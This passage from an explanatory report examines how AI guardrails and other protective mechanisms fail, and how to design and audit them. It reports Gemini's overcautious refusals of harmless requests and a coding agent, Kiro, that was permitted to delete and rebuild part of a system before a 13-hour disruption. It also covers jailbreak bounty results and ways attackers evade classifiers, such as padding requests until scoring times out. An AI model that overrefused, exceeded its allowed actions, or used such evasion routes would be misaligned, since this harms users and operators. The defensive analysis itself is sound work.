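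The last column counts attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. These counts are too small to rank the systems. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The three newer systems combined had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous rate, which is better evidence that reading the request and reply together helps. But Anthropic changed the test questions and the rewards for testers partway through.

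The delay a check adds depends on when it runs, not just on how much computation it uses. An input check delays the reply by its full running time if the model waits for it, but hardly delays it if both run at the same time. An output check adds little delay if it can process text as fast as the model generates it. If it needs the whole reply first, the user sees nothing until the model has finished and the check is done.

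Simple rules are faster still. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, timed the checks in a system that stores what AI agents remember between sessions. Saving a memory took about 11 milliseconds. Confirming that the request was current and listing the other stores to update took 0.044 milliseconds together, while writing three entries to an encrypted log took 7.7 milliseconds. Almost all of the delay came from keeping a record that would survive a crash.

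### What the classifiers prevent

Anthropic can estimate D₀, the damage without the mechanism, more directly than most operators because it has versions of its models without refusal training. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' attacks against different combinations of layers:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
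| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training did little against these attacks by people trying to get past it, but it presumably does more against a person who simply asks. Few attacks succeeded even with no protection, probably because testers had altered the questions so much to avoid the guards that the answers were no longer harmful.

In another test, the researchers generated thousands of attacks on the chemical-weapons version and kept only those that worked on a model without refusal training. Of these, 86 percent succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, and fewer than 5 percent succeeded when the classifiers were added.

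People also tried to break the prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, and none of their 113 reports showed it answering all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report at first seemed to show this, but the classifier had flagged the replies, and a mistake in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through before the block took effect.

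Attacks that get past the classifiers often make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on a set of difficult science questions. The model got 74 percent right without a disguise, 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other, so a successful attacker may get worse help than an unguarded model would give.

All these tests come from the company that makes the classifiers. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward program found general ways to defeat the two-classifier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

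The benefit can be set against the false blocks with the condition from the earlier arithmetic, p × d × H > (1−p) × f × L. Suppose one request in a million is a serious attempt to get help with such a weapon (p) and the classifiers stop 95 percent of these (d). The harm averted by stopping one attempt (H) then has to exceed the loss from one false block (L) by the following factors:

| Share of harmless requests refused (f) | Required ratio of H to L |
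|---|---|
| 44% | 460,000 |
| 0.38% | 4,000 |
| 0.05% | 530 |

A factor of 530 is easy to reach if the model's help would bring someone noticeably closer to killing many people, but much harder if the same information is in a library or the guard blocks crude jokes. The figure for p is a guess, and nobody outside the companies has the data to improve it.

### Outages

Few public incident reports attribute an outage to an AI guardrail. The best-documented outages of AI services had other causes, though two of them began in more ordinary protective software.

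On November 18, 2025, an oversized bot-detection file crashed Cloudflare's traffic software, making ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. The models were still working. The bot filter protected the websites and was unrelated to what the models wrote.

On December 11, 2024, OpenAI's services were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. According to the company's account, engineers had installed new monitoring software to improve reliability. On the largest groups of machines, it sent so many queries to Kubernetes, the software that manages the machines, that Kubernetes stopped responding and programs could no longer find one another. The problem had not appeared in tests, which used a smaller group. During the rollout, programs kept working for a while by using stored addresses, so the rollout continued. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed Kubernetes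 to remove the monitor, and it was not responding. Nothing had been broken before the monitor was installed, so D₀ was zero.

The small number of reported guardrail outages is weak evidence that they are rare. A status page may list only "elevated errors", which could mean either a crashed classifier or a shortage of processors. A classifier that fails open causes no outage, and the company has little reason to announce the failure.

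### Safeguards that misfired in training

When a mistake gets into training, the model itself learns the wrong behavior. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes an early example at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers were training a language model to write text that people rated highly. A second program had learned to predict the ratings, and the model's reward was the predicted rating minus a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. As a safeguard, the researchers had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings.

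A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which kept the language fluent. The model soon wrote only explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished.

A bug in ordinary training code started the failure, but the safeguard determined its form. Raters had been instructed to mark one kind of text as the worst possible, so the reversed reward favored that kind most. Without the instruction, the model would still have learned to write text that people disliked, but it would have been less likely to settle on this kind. Nobody released the model, so the damage was a wasted training run. The researchers suggested letting any rater halt training, as workers on a Toyota assembly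 line can stop the line.

Image generators tend to draw doctors as men and most people as white. As a safeguard against this, Google tuned the one in its Gemini chatbot to show a wider range of people. But in February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War or the founders of the United States got racially diverse groups. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, about three weeks after launch.

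Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive responsible, explained that the tuning had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Both are false trips, because the safeguard altered or blocked pictures that needed no correction.

For the historical pictures, D₀ was close to zero, because an untuned model would probably have drawn the soldiers more or less correctly. For a request such as "a doctor", the tuning may have been an improvement. Google could not quickly separate the two kinds of request, so it stopped generating pictures of people and did not begin to restore the feature until late August, for paying subscribers.

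### Two studies of checks on running systems

The memory system built by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows how a protection can pass its tests and still not work. They designed eleven tests, most of which injected a fault or a forbidden request. One test made a restore from backup fail halfway and checked that the original data came back. They ran each test 200 times, and 2,199 of the 2,200 runs succeeded. In the one failed run, the system refused a valid request because the part that writes data was briefly unavailable.

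While the system was passing these tests, it had ten other defects, which the developers found by using it on two machines for a month. Two of the ten were errors in their own earlier paper, and several others were in features that had nothing to do with safety. Two involved protections directly:

- A health monitor reported that all was well while the search by meaning was switched off for over an hour. It judged the search by an output that the monitor itself controlled.
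- An availability check found one inconsistent record and answered every request with "service unavailable", indefinitely, although the store was working.

The first is a missed action. The second is a very small but complete outage caused by a safety mechanism, with a D₀ of zero.

The tests missed these defects because they covered only failures the developers had imagined. Neither defect needed an injected fault. One of the learning features had recorded 1,405 choices in the store they were using and learned no preference from them, yet its counters kept rising as if it were working. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that a mechanism's own signals can't reveal that it has failed, so the check has to come from outside the mechanism.

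They also withdrew their earlier estimate of how long the protections take. They had calculated it by subtracting the time for unprotected writes from the time for protected ones. When they repeated the test, the protected writes were faster, which would be impossible if the protections were the only difference. The two versions also differed in other ways that the researchers have not fully identified. The same problem can affect any estimate of D₀ that relies on switching a mechanism off.

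This evidence comes from one system, examined by the people who built it, and they don't know how many of its mechanisms they never checked. It shows that protections can be broken despite a nearly perfect test record, but not how often that happens.

Guardrails around Meta's tests of its recommendation system, which ranks what users see in their feeds, have a longer record. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta tests new code by replaying recorded requests to it. Some of the new code's calls go to live services that real users depend on, which makes the tests realistic but dangerous. In one case, new code sent wrongly arranged data to a shared prediction service, and the machines that received it could not serve anyone until they were restarted.

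Meta uses three protections. Each has its own cost:

- **Separate copies.** Test traffic for some services goes to copies that no user depends on. Over 90 days, programs on these copies crashed more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the ones serving users. Many were the same crash repeating, so there were far fewer distinct faults. The copies use under 1 percent of the capacity of the services they stand in for, but Meta cannot afford copies of everything.
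- **Monitors.** Where a service has to be shared, a monitor stops the test if the service appears to be in trouble. In three months, monitors stopped about 5 percent of tests.
- **Restricted routing.** Test traffic goes to one group of machines, so a bad request can crash only that group. The extra load may slow the group down.

About 81 percent of the monitors' stops came from a signal that the shared service was unhealthy, which doesn't show that the test was the cause. Roughly 4 percent of all tests were therefore stopped without proof that they had caused a problem, and a single disturbance could stop several at once. Nadgowda and colleagues don't say how many of these were false trips. A false trip does Meta little harm because engineers can run the test again, but a missed action can disable machines that users need.

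The monitors are too slow for some faults. They typically took one or two minutes to stop a test after first detecting a problem, but a single bad request can disable a machine immediately. In the 81 days after all three protections were in place, Meta recorded no harm to shared services from the kinds of fault these protections target. The researchers don't claim that the guardrails alone explain this, and the new code kept producing faults.

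### Are guardrails the main source of failure in any AI system?

Safeguards were probably the main cause of failure in Gemini's generation of pictures of people for a few weeks. Google withdrew the feature because of what the safeguards did, and no other fault in it was nearly as important. Llama 2 with its original prompt may be a second case, but the evidence comes from a set of trick questions, and nobody has published how often it refused ordinary users.

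For current services as a whole, however, the available figures suggest that ordinary outages cause more failures than guardrails do. Anthropic's classifiers refuse one exchange in 2,000. A service that is up 99.9 percent of the time fails about one request in 1,000 through outages, which is twice that rate even without counting wrong answers. But the classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon, and their rate excludes refusals by the model itself and by other filters. A full comparison would need all of them measured on the same traffic.

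Collections of AI accidents can't settle the question either. Ng and colleagues gathered 52 incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and recorded which outside layer could have prevented each one. This method can be used to identify guardrails that were missing or too weak, but it would miss a guardrail that caused an incident. It also relies on hindsight, since a filter that would have stopped a known accident might also have blocked a great deal of harmless work.

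Some incidents have more than one possible explanation. Press reports blamed a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business on Kiro, a coding agent that engineers had allowed to delete and rebuild part of a system. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. If Amazon is right, a permission check failed to stop the agent, which is a missed action.

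## Designing and auditing a guardrail

Engineers have tried remedies for most of the failures described so far, but nearly all of the remedies have drawbacks. An invented example makes the drawbacks easier to compare. A company runs a chatbot that receives a million requests a day, and up to 30 a second at peak. A text classifier scores how harmful each request looks and blocks those that score above a threshold before they reach the language model. As in the earlier arithmetic, one request in 10,000 is bad, and the classifier catches 95 percent of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the good ones.

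### Limiting how much it can do at once

At peak, this classifier blocks about 9 of the 1,800 requests that arrive each minute. If it suddenly blocks hundreds, the cause is much more likely to be a faulty rule than a surge in requests from criminals. The company can cap blocks at 90 a minute. When blocks reach the cap, the software suspends the newest rules and alerts staff. If that doesn't help, the software treats the classifier as broken. Without the cap, a rule that blocks everything would stop 1,800 requests a minute until someone noticed.

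An attacker can trip the cap by sending 90 obviously bad requests in a minute. Counting blocked accounts instead of blocked requests makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

Health checks need a similar limit, like the one AWS planned after its October 2025 outage, and it has to take effect while enough servers remain to handle the traffic. Twilio's *How to use Health Checks to improve AWS Load Balancer Resiliency* describes address records that list every server when all of them fail their checks, so that users can at least reach a degraded service. But if one server still passes, the records list only that one, and it receives all the traffic.

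### Failing open or failing closed

The company also has to decide what happens to requests when the classifier gives no score. Let p again be the share of bad requests, H the harm averted by stopping one, and L the loss from blocking a good one. During an outage, letting every request through (failing open) causes an average harm of p × H per request, and blocking every request (failing closed) causes an average loss of (1−p) × L. Failing closed is better only if H is more than (1−p)/p times L, or about 10,000 times L here.

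The classifier is worth running once H reaches 53 times L, but it should fail closed only once H reaches 10,000 times L. The two thresholds are far apart because a working classifier wrongly blocks one good request in 200, while one that has failed closed blocks them all. If H is between the two thresholds, the company should run the classifier but let it fail open.

Refusing only some requests during an outage can work better than refusing all or none. Suppose a short keyword list marks 2 percent of all requests as sensitive, including 80 percent of the bad ones. Refusing only the marked requests is the best of the three options when H is between about 250 and 49,000 times L. Below that range, it is better to allow everything, and above it, to refuse everything. To avoid depending on code that runs only in emergencies, the company should apply the keyword list to every request and record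 the result, even when the classifier is working.

H and L also differ between customers. A shop loses sales when a bot filter blocks visitors, while a bank may worry more about automated login attempts. After its December 2025 outage, Cloudflare (2025) said some of its services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

### Keeping the last good version

If a Cloudflare machine can't read a new configuration file, it now keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". It fails open or closed only if it has no old file, and engineers have chosen between the two case by case. Cloudflare says a bad bot-detection file like the one of November 2025 would now reach only a small percentage of traffic.

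Outdated rules miss new attacks, and an outdated permissions list still admits an employee dismissed that morning. Each kind of file therefore needs an age limit. A list of bot features might be usable for a day, but a list of revoked passwords for only a few minutes. Machines also need to report which version they are using. Otherwise, updates can stop and protection can weaken without staff noticing.

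### Releasing new rules

Until its 2025 outages, Cloudflare released new software in stages but sent settings to most of its servers within seconds. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, concludes that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. A new internal tool, Snapstone, now releases settings gradually, monitors the effects and reverses a release that causes trouble. Releases can still be frequent when they are staged, and Cloudflare's system for running customers' programs had more than 50 staged releases in one week.

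Suppose a rule breaks every request it handles, and the company needs four minutes to detect and remove it. If the company releases the rule to all machines at once, it loses four minutes of traffic. If it releases the rule to 1 percent of machines first, it loses the equivalent of 2.4 seconds of traffic. But if it releases rules to 1, 10, 50 and then 100 percent of machines at ten-minute intervals, the average machine waits 24 minutes for a good rule.

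Subtle mistakes are hard to detect in small stages. At peak, 1 percent of the chatbot's traffic is 18 requests a minute. A rule that blocks a fifth of requests would block about 18 in five minutes, compared with fewer than one normally, so an automatic reversal at five blocks would almost always catch it. A rule that only doubles wrong blocks, from 0.5 to 1 percent of requests, would block about one in the same time. To detect that reliably, the company needs about 2,800 requests, which takes more than two and a half hours at this stage.

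Running the rule in shadow mode, where it scores requests but can't block them, solves this problem. The company can apply the rule to all traffic and collect 2,800 requests in about a minute and a half. Shadow mode is not entirely safe, though, because the rule that overloaded Cloudflare's processors in 2019 couldn't block anything either. A careful release starts in shadow mode on a few machines, expands to all of them, and only then lets the rule block requests, in stages.

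### An off switch that works without the guardrail

Staff need a way to turn a guardrail off that doesn't depend on anything the guardrail can break. Cloudflare's kill switch for firewall rules had worked in several incidents before it set off the December 2025 outage. Engineers followed the written procedure, but their first use of the switch on one type of rule exposed a coding mistake that had gone unnoticed for many years. Tests of the switch must therefore cover every type of rule it can disable. Cloudflare's newer traffic software did not have the problem because it is written in Rust, a programming language whose strict checks prevent this kind of mistake.

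Staff also have to be able to reach the switch. During both of Cloudflare's late-2025 outages, its own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings either, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot check, which was down.

Cloudflare has since set up backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and on April 7, 2026, more than 200 employees practiced using them. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access. Wider access lets staff fix problems faster, but it also gives an attacker more accounts to target.

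### Fallbacks that run only in emergencies

A fallback is a different way of getting the same result when the usual way fails. Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its distributed systems, according to *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* by AWS engineer Jacob Gabrielson.

His main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site around 2001. The site had begun to show delivery times for every product, sometimes for 25 or more on a page. The database that held them couldn't keep up, so engineers gave each web server a cache of recent results. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and the web servers overwhelmed the database. Every page stopped loading, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database, stopped operating. Without the fallback to the database, the pages would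 only have lacked delivery times.

Gabrielson writes that simulating a single cache failure would not have revealed the danger, because the problem arose only when caches failed on many machines. Suppose 100 servers each have a cache that answers 95 percent of queries. If one cache fails, the load on the database rises by 19 percent, which the database can probably handle. If all of them fail, the load rises to 20 times its normal level.

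He also questions the logic of the design, since the cache would have been unnecessary if the database could have handled the full load. A fallback usually has some drawback, or it would be the normal method, and it starts running when the system is already in trouble. Because it runs so rarely, its bugs can stay hidden until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works.

Amazon prefers to make the normal method more reliable, or to let the calling program handle the error. It also sends data out before anyone needs it. For example, AWS delivers security credentials to its virtual machines hours before the old ones expire, so a short interruption in delivery does no harm. If a second method is essential, Amazon runs it continuously alongside the first and uses the results of both. This keeps the second method tested, but Amazon has to pay to run both.

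The essay's argument rests on Amazon's experience and one detailed case. It can't show how often fallbacks fail, because the ones that worked caused no outages to write about. The argument is most convincing where the fallback puts load on something that other services share. Keeping the last good configuration file carries much less of this risk, because each machine reads its own copy with the same code it always uses.

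### The Simplex arrangement

Some systems can't avoid having a second method. A self-driving car needs machine learning to recognize its surroundings, but nobody can prove that a learned program will always recognize an obstacle. One solution is Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. A complex controller does the normal work. A much simpler one, whose behavior engineers can verify, takes over when a monitor detects that the system is about to leave the region where the simple controller can keep it safe.

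The takeover must happen while the car still has room to stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a verified program that detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings, so more distant obstacles have to be taller. The car's speed is safe only if it can stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Suppose that distance is 40 meters for an obstacle of a given height, the car takes half a second to react, and it brakes at 5 meters per second squared. At speed v, it needs 0.5v + v²/10 meters to stop, so the highest safe speed is about 17.7 meters per second, or 64 kilometers an hour.

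Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned driving program's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each arrangement ten times with an obstacle in the car's own lane and ten times with one in a neighboring lane.

| Arrangement | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in neighboring lane |
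|---|---|---|
| Learned program alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Older Simplex design | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| New design | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The safety layer prevented every collision when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, but the older design braked to a stop in nine of ten runs when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger. Those nine stops count as mechanism-caused under the counterfactual test, with D₀ equal to zero. They might be less serious on a road than they looked in the test, where a run ended as soon as emergency braking stopped the car. With only ten runs, each figure also has a wide margin of error.

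The older design stopped so often because its safety layer had no lane information. Safety standards forbid such a layer to use information from unverified learned software. Bansal and colleagues relax this rule by letting the safety layer use the lane markings the learned program detects. The layer then brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the accelerator for those in the next lane.

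The new design lets the safety layer use another component's output only if that output neither depends on obstacle detection nor feeds into it. If the safety layer used the output of an earlier step that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, one fault in that step could cause both to fail. Even with independent information, the new design does worse than the old one when lane and obstacle detection fail together. If each fault had a 50 percent chance of spreading to every later step, the car would act wrongly 75 percent of the time with no safety layer, 50 percent with the old design and 62.5 percent with the new one. The guarantees also assume that sensors work and obstacles stand still.

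In a separate test, the safety layer gave a different driving program the location of the missed obstacle and let it plan a new route before taking over. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Simplex suits dangers that are easy to define, such as a collision or an AI agent exceeding its payment limit. No one has a simple, verifiable rule for deciding whether a paragraph is harmful, so the chatbot's keyword list is a crude backup with no guarantee. Simplex also has the weakness Gabrielson warns about, because the simple controller seldom takes over. Verification reduces the risk of hidden bugs, but engineers still have to practice the takeover.

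### Injecting faults into the guardrail

An audit of a guardrail breaks the service to check whether the guardrail responds, as an ordinary fault-injection test does, but it also breaks the guardrail to check what happens to the service. Testers write down the acceptable result before each experiment. For AI agents, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends specifying which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery should take.

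Suppose the chatbot's classifier runs on four machines that can each score 15 requests a second. A score normally takes 50 milliseconds. If no score arrives within 300 milliseconds, the chatbot follows its outage policy, refusing requests that the keyword list marks as sensitive and letting the rest through. Testers run the experiments on a copy of the service, replaying recorded requests at peak volume.

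| Injection | Expected behavior | Measurement | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.5% of good requests blocked | Wrong blocks and added delay | Over 2% blocked |
| Latency: 200 milliseconds added to each score | Every request still gets a score | Queue length and users' waiting time | Queue grows at three checks in a row |
| Latency: one second added | Outage policy after 300 milliseconds, with no retries | Classifier calls per request and share refused | Over 1.1 calls per request or over 3% refused |
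| Corruption: rule file with blank fields, duplicates or too many entries | Machine rejects the file, keeps the old one and raises an alarm | Crashes, version in use and time to alarm | First crash |
| Corruption: every score says "certainly harmful" | The cap acts within a minute | Good requests blocked before it acts | Two minutes without action |
| Cascade: two machines stop at peak and return ten minutes later | Outage policy for requests that wait too long, then full recovery | Queue length and recovery time | Queue still growing a minute after the machines return |
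| Operator mistake: threshold of 0.08 instead of 0.8 | Automatic reversal at the first release stage | Requests blocked and time to reversal | Ten minutes |
| Operator mistake: a bad rule goes live while normal login is down | Staff switch the classifier off by the backup route | Time taken and whether the chatbot keeps answering | Fifteen minutes |

The shorter delay in the latency tests stays within the time limit, so it shows whether requests pile up while the classifier appears to be working. The longer delay tests the outage policy. In the cascade test, the two remaining machines can only just handle 30 requests a second if nothing goes wrong, so any retries will overload them. Returning the stopped machines to service then shows whether the overload continues after its cause is gone.

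Testers should repeat each experiment with the classifier turned off to apply the counterfactual test. They should also plant some bad requests in each run, because otherwise a classifier that lets everything through would appear to work. The planted requests need a label that keeps them out of the company's abuse statistics but that the classifier cannot read.

### How many tests are enough

Ordinary traffic contains plenty of legitimate requests for measuring false trips. In a sample of 10,000 with 40 wrong blocks, the measured rate is 0.4 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 0.54 percent, so the result doesn't show that the classifier meets a limit of 0.5 percent. With 80 wrong blocks in a sample of 20,000, the measured rate is the same, but the upper bound falls just below the limit. Reviewers only need to read the 80 or so requests that the classifier blocked, not all 20,000.

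The same 20,000 requests would include only about two bad ones. Testers therefore have to write or collect bad requests to measure missed actions.

| Test | Sample | Passing result | What a pass shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good requests blocked | 20,000 ordinary requests | At most 80 | True rate below 0.5% |
| Bad requests caught | 500 planted requests | At least 475 | Over 92% of such requests caught |
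| Bad requests stopped while the classifier is down | The same 500 | At least 380 | Over 70% stopped |
| Malformed rule files | 3,000 different files | No crash | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 such files cause a crash |
| Loss of two machines at peak | 60 runs | Full recovery every time | Recovery fails in under 5% of such cases |
| Switching off by the backup route | 5 drills | Under 15 minutes every time | Failure in under 45% of such drills |

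The sample size for malformed files comes from the 3/n rule. At three seconds a file, a script can test all 3,000 in two and a half hours, but the files have to be truly different. Drills involve people, so a company can't run enough of them to prove that its staff are reliable. Five good drills are still useful, mainly because each may uncover an expired password or an out-of-date instruction.

The limits should depend on the harms. If H is 200 times L, this classifier does more good than harm as long as it wrongly blocks less than about 1.9 percent of good requests, so a limit of 0.5 percent leaves a wide margin. If H is 60 times L, the break-even rate is 0.57 percent, just above that limit, and the company should either test more requests or question whether it needs the classifier.

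### Keeping the experiments from causing outages

AWS recommends running such experiments at least monthly, outside the live service, and blocking new releases that fail. It also recommends quarterly "game days", when staff respond to deliberate failures in a realistic environment and practice using their alarms and written procedures.

Copies of a service never match it exactly, so some faults appear only in live systems. Netflix's chaos-engineering platform, ChAP, sends a small share of live traffic to two groups of machines, one with an injected fault and one without, and ends the experiment if the two groups' measurements diverge. For the chatbot, 1 percent of peak traffic for ten minutes is 180 requests. If the company tolerates 1,000 failed requests a day, it could run five such experiments a day even if every exposed request failed.

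A stopping rule can itself fail, either by stopping a test unnecessarily or by not stopping one when it should. At Meta, Nadgowda and colleagues ignore readings from the warm-up period, compare later ones with a baseline from the start of monitoring, and stop a test only after several bad readings in a row. They also label test traffic so that a service's error records show which experiment sent a bad request. The labels are less useful when a service batches requests, because an error may then implicate every experiment in the batch.

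Experiments can have side effects that no crash monitor detects. When Meta replayed old requests for an outdated model, the system counted the model as still in use and delayed deleting it. Meta now usually replays only requests from the last one to four hours. It also skips tests that a code change cannot affect, which cut the number of tests run on proposed changes by a quarter.

These tests have found faults in protections. One Meta service used a timeout to stop slow requests from tying it up. The timeout canceled the requests but left a background task running, which then used memory that the service had already released. This fault appeared only when the timeout acted. Ordinary traffic rarely triggered it, and the change had passed its earlier checks, but replayed requests triggered it repeatedly and machines began to crash. Automatic monitoring detected the crashes quickly, but engineers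 still had to work out which experiment's traffic was responsible. In another case, test code sent wrongly arranged data to a shared service. That fault later came back through other routes because engineers had not found every program that could send such data.

### Attackers who break the guard on purpose

The comparison between failing open and failing closed assumed that bad requests arrive at random, but an attacker can cause the outage. If the chatbot's classifier takes longer to score long texts, an attacker can pad a bad request until scoring takes more than 300 milliseconds, and the request goes through unchecked. An attacker can also use physical faults to get past a protection. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) defeated a hardware memory protection in an emulator with one or two precisely placed faults. The protection's designers had excluded this kind of attack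 from their guarantees.

If attackers raise the share of bad requests during an outage from one in 10,000 to one in 100, failing closed becomes the better choice once H exceeds 99 times L, rather than about 10,000 times L. The keyword list also helps less, because attackers can avoid its words. Some guards should therefore fail closed from the start. A login check that fails open admits anyone, and a filter that blocks help with weapons of mass destruction guards against harm so large that refusing questions for a few minutes hardly matters.

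The company can treat the chatbot's two kinds of timeout differently. The software sends the classifier a short, harmless test request every second. If the test request gets a score on time but a user's request doesn't, the user's request is probably the cause, and the chatbot refuses it. If both time out, the problem is in the classifier itself, and the outage policy applies. This method blocks some people who paste in long documents, and it fails if the attacker can overload the whole classifier.

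If a guardrail classifier fails closed, an attacker who can crash it can shut down the service for everyone. A company that expects attacks has to allow for deliberate crashes when it estimates the harm from failing open and from failing closed. It also has to limit how much of the classifier's capacity any one user can take up.

### Faults nobody thought to inject

Testers can inject only the faults they have imagined, so an audit needs evidence from normal operation as well.

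False trips are the easiest to count. The chatbot's classifier blocks about 5,000 good requests a day, so staff can read a random sample of blocks every week and track the number of wrong blocks per 1,000 good requests. The share of blocks that are wrong is a poor measure here, because it would be about 98 percent even if the classifier were working as intended. Complaints help locate the problem, but many people who are wrongly blocked leave without complaining.

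Missed actions are much harder to find this way. The classifier misses about five bad requests a day, or one in every 200,000 requests, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 random requests, on average, to find one. The company has to rely instead on outside reports and on investigating every incident, including those that did no damage.

Each incident should then lead to a new test or rule. Cloudflare keeps a set of engineering rules called the Codex, some of which come from past outages. One bans the programming shortcut that crashed its software in November 2025. AI programs check all new code against the rules and send possible violations to people for review. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped the code behind both late-2025 outages, though it wrote them knowing what had gone wrong. The code checker is also a guardrail, so its false trips need counting too.

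A company can roughly estimate how many faults it has missed by asking two teams to list possible faults separately. Suppose one team lists 20, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists together contain 25 different faults, so about five are missing from both. If the teams have similar training, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the real number of missing faults will be higher than this estimate.
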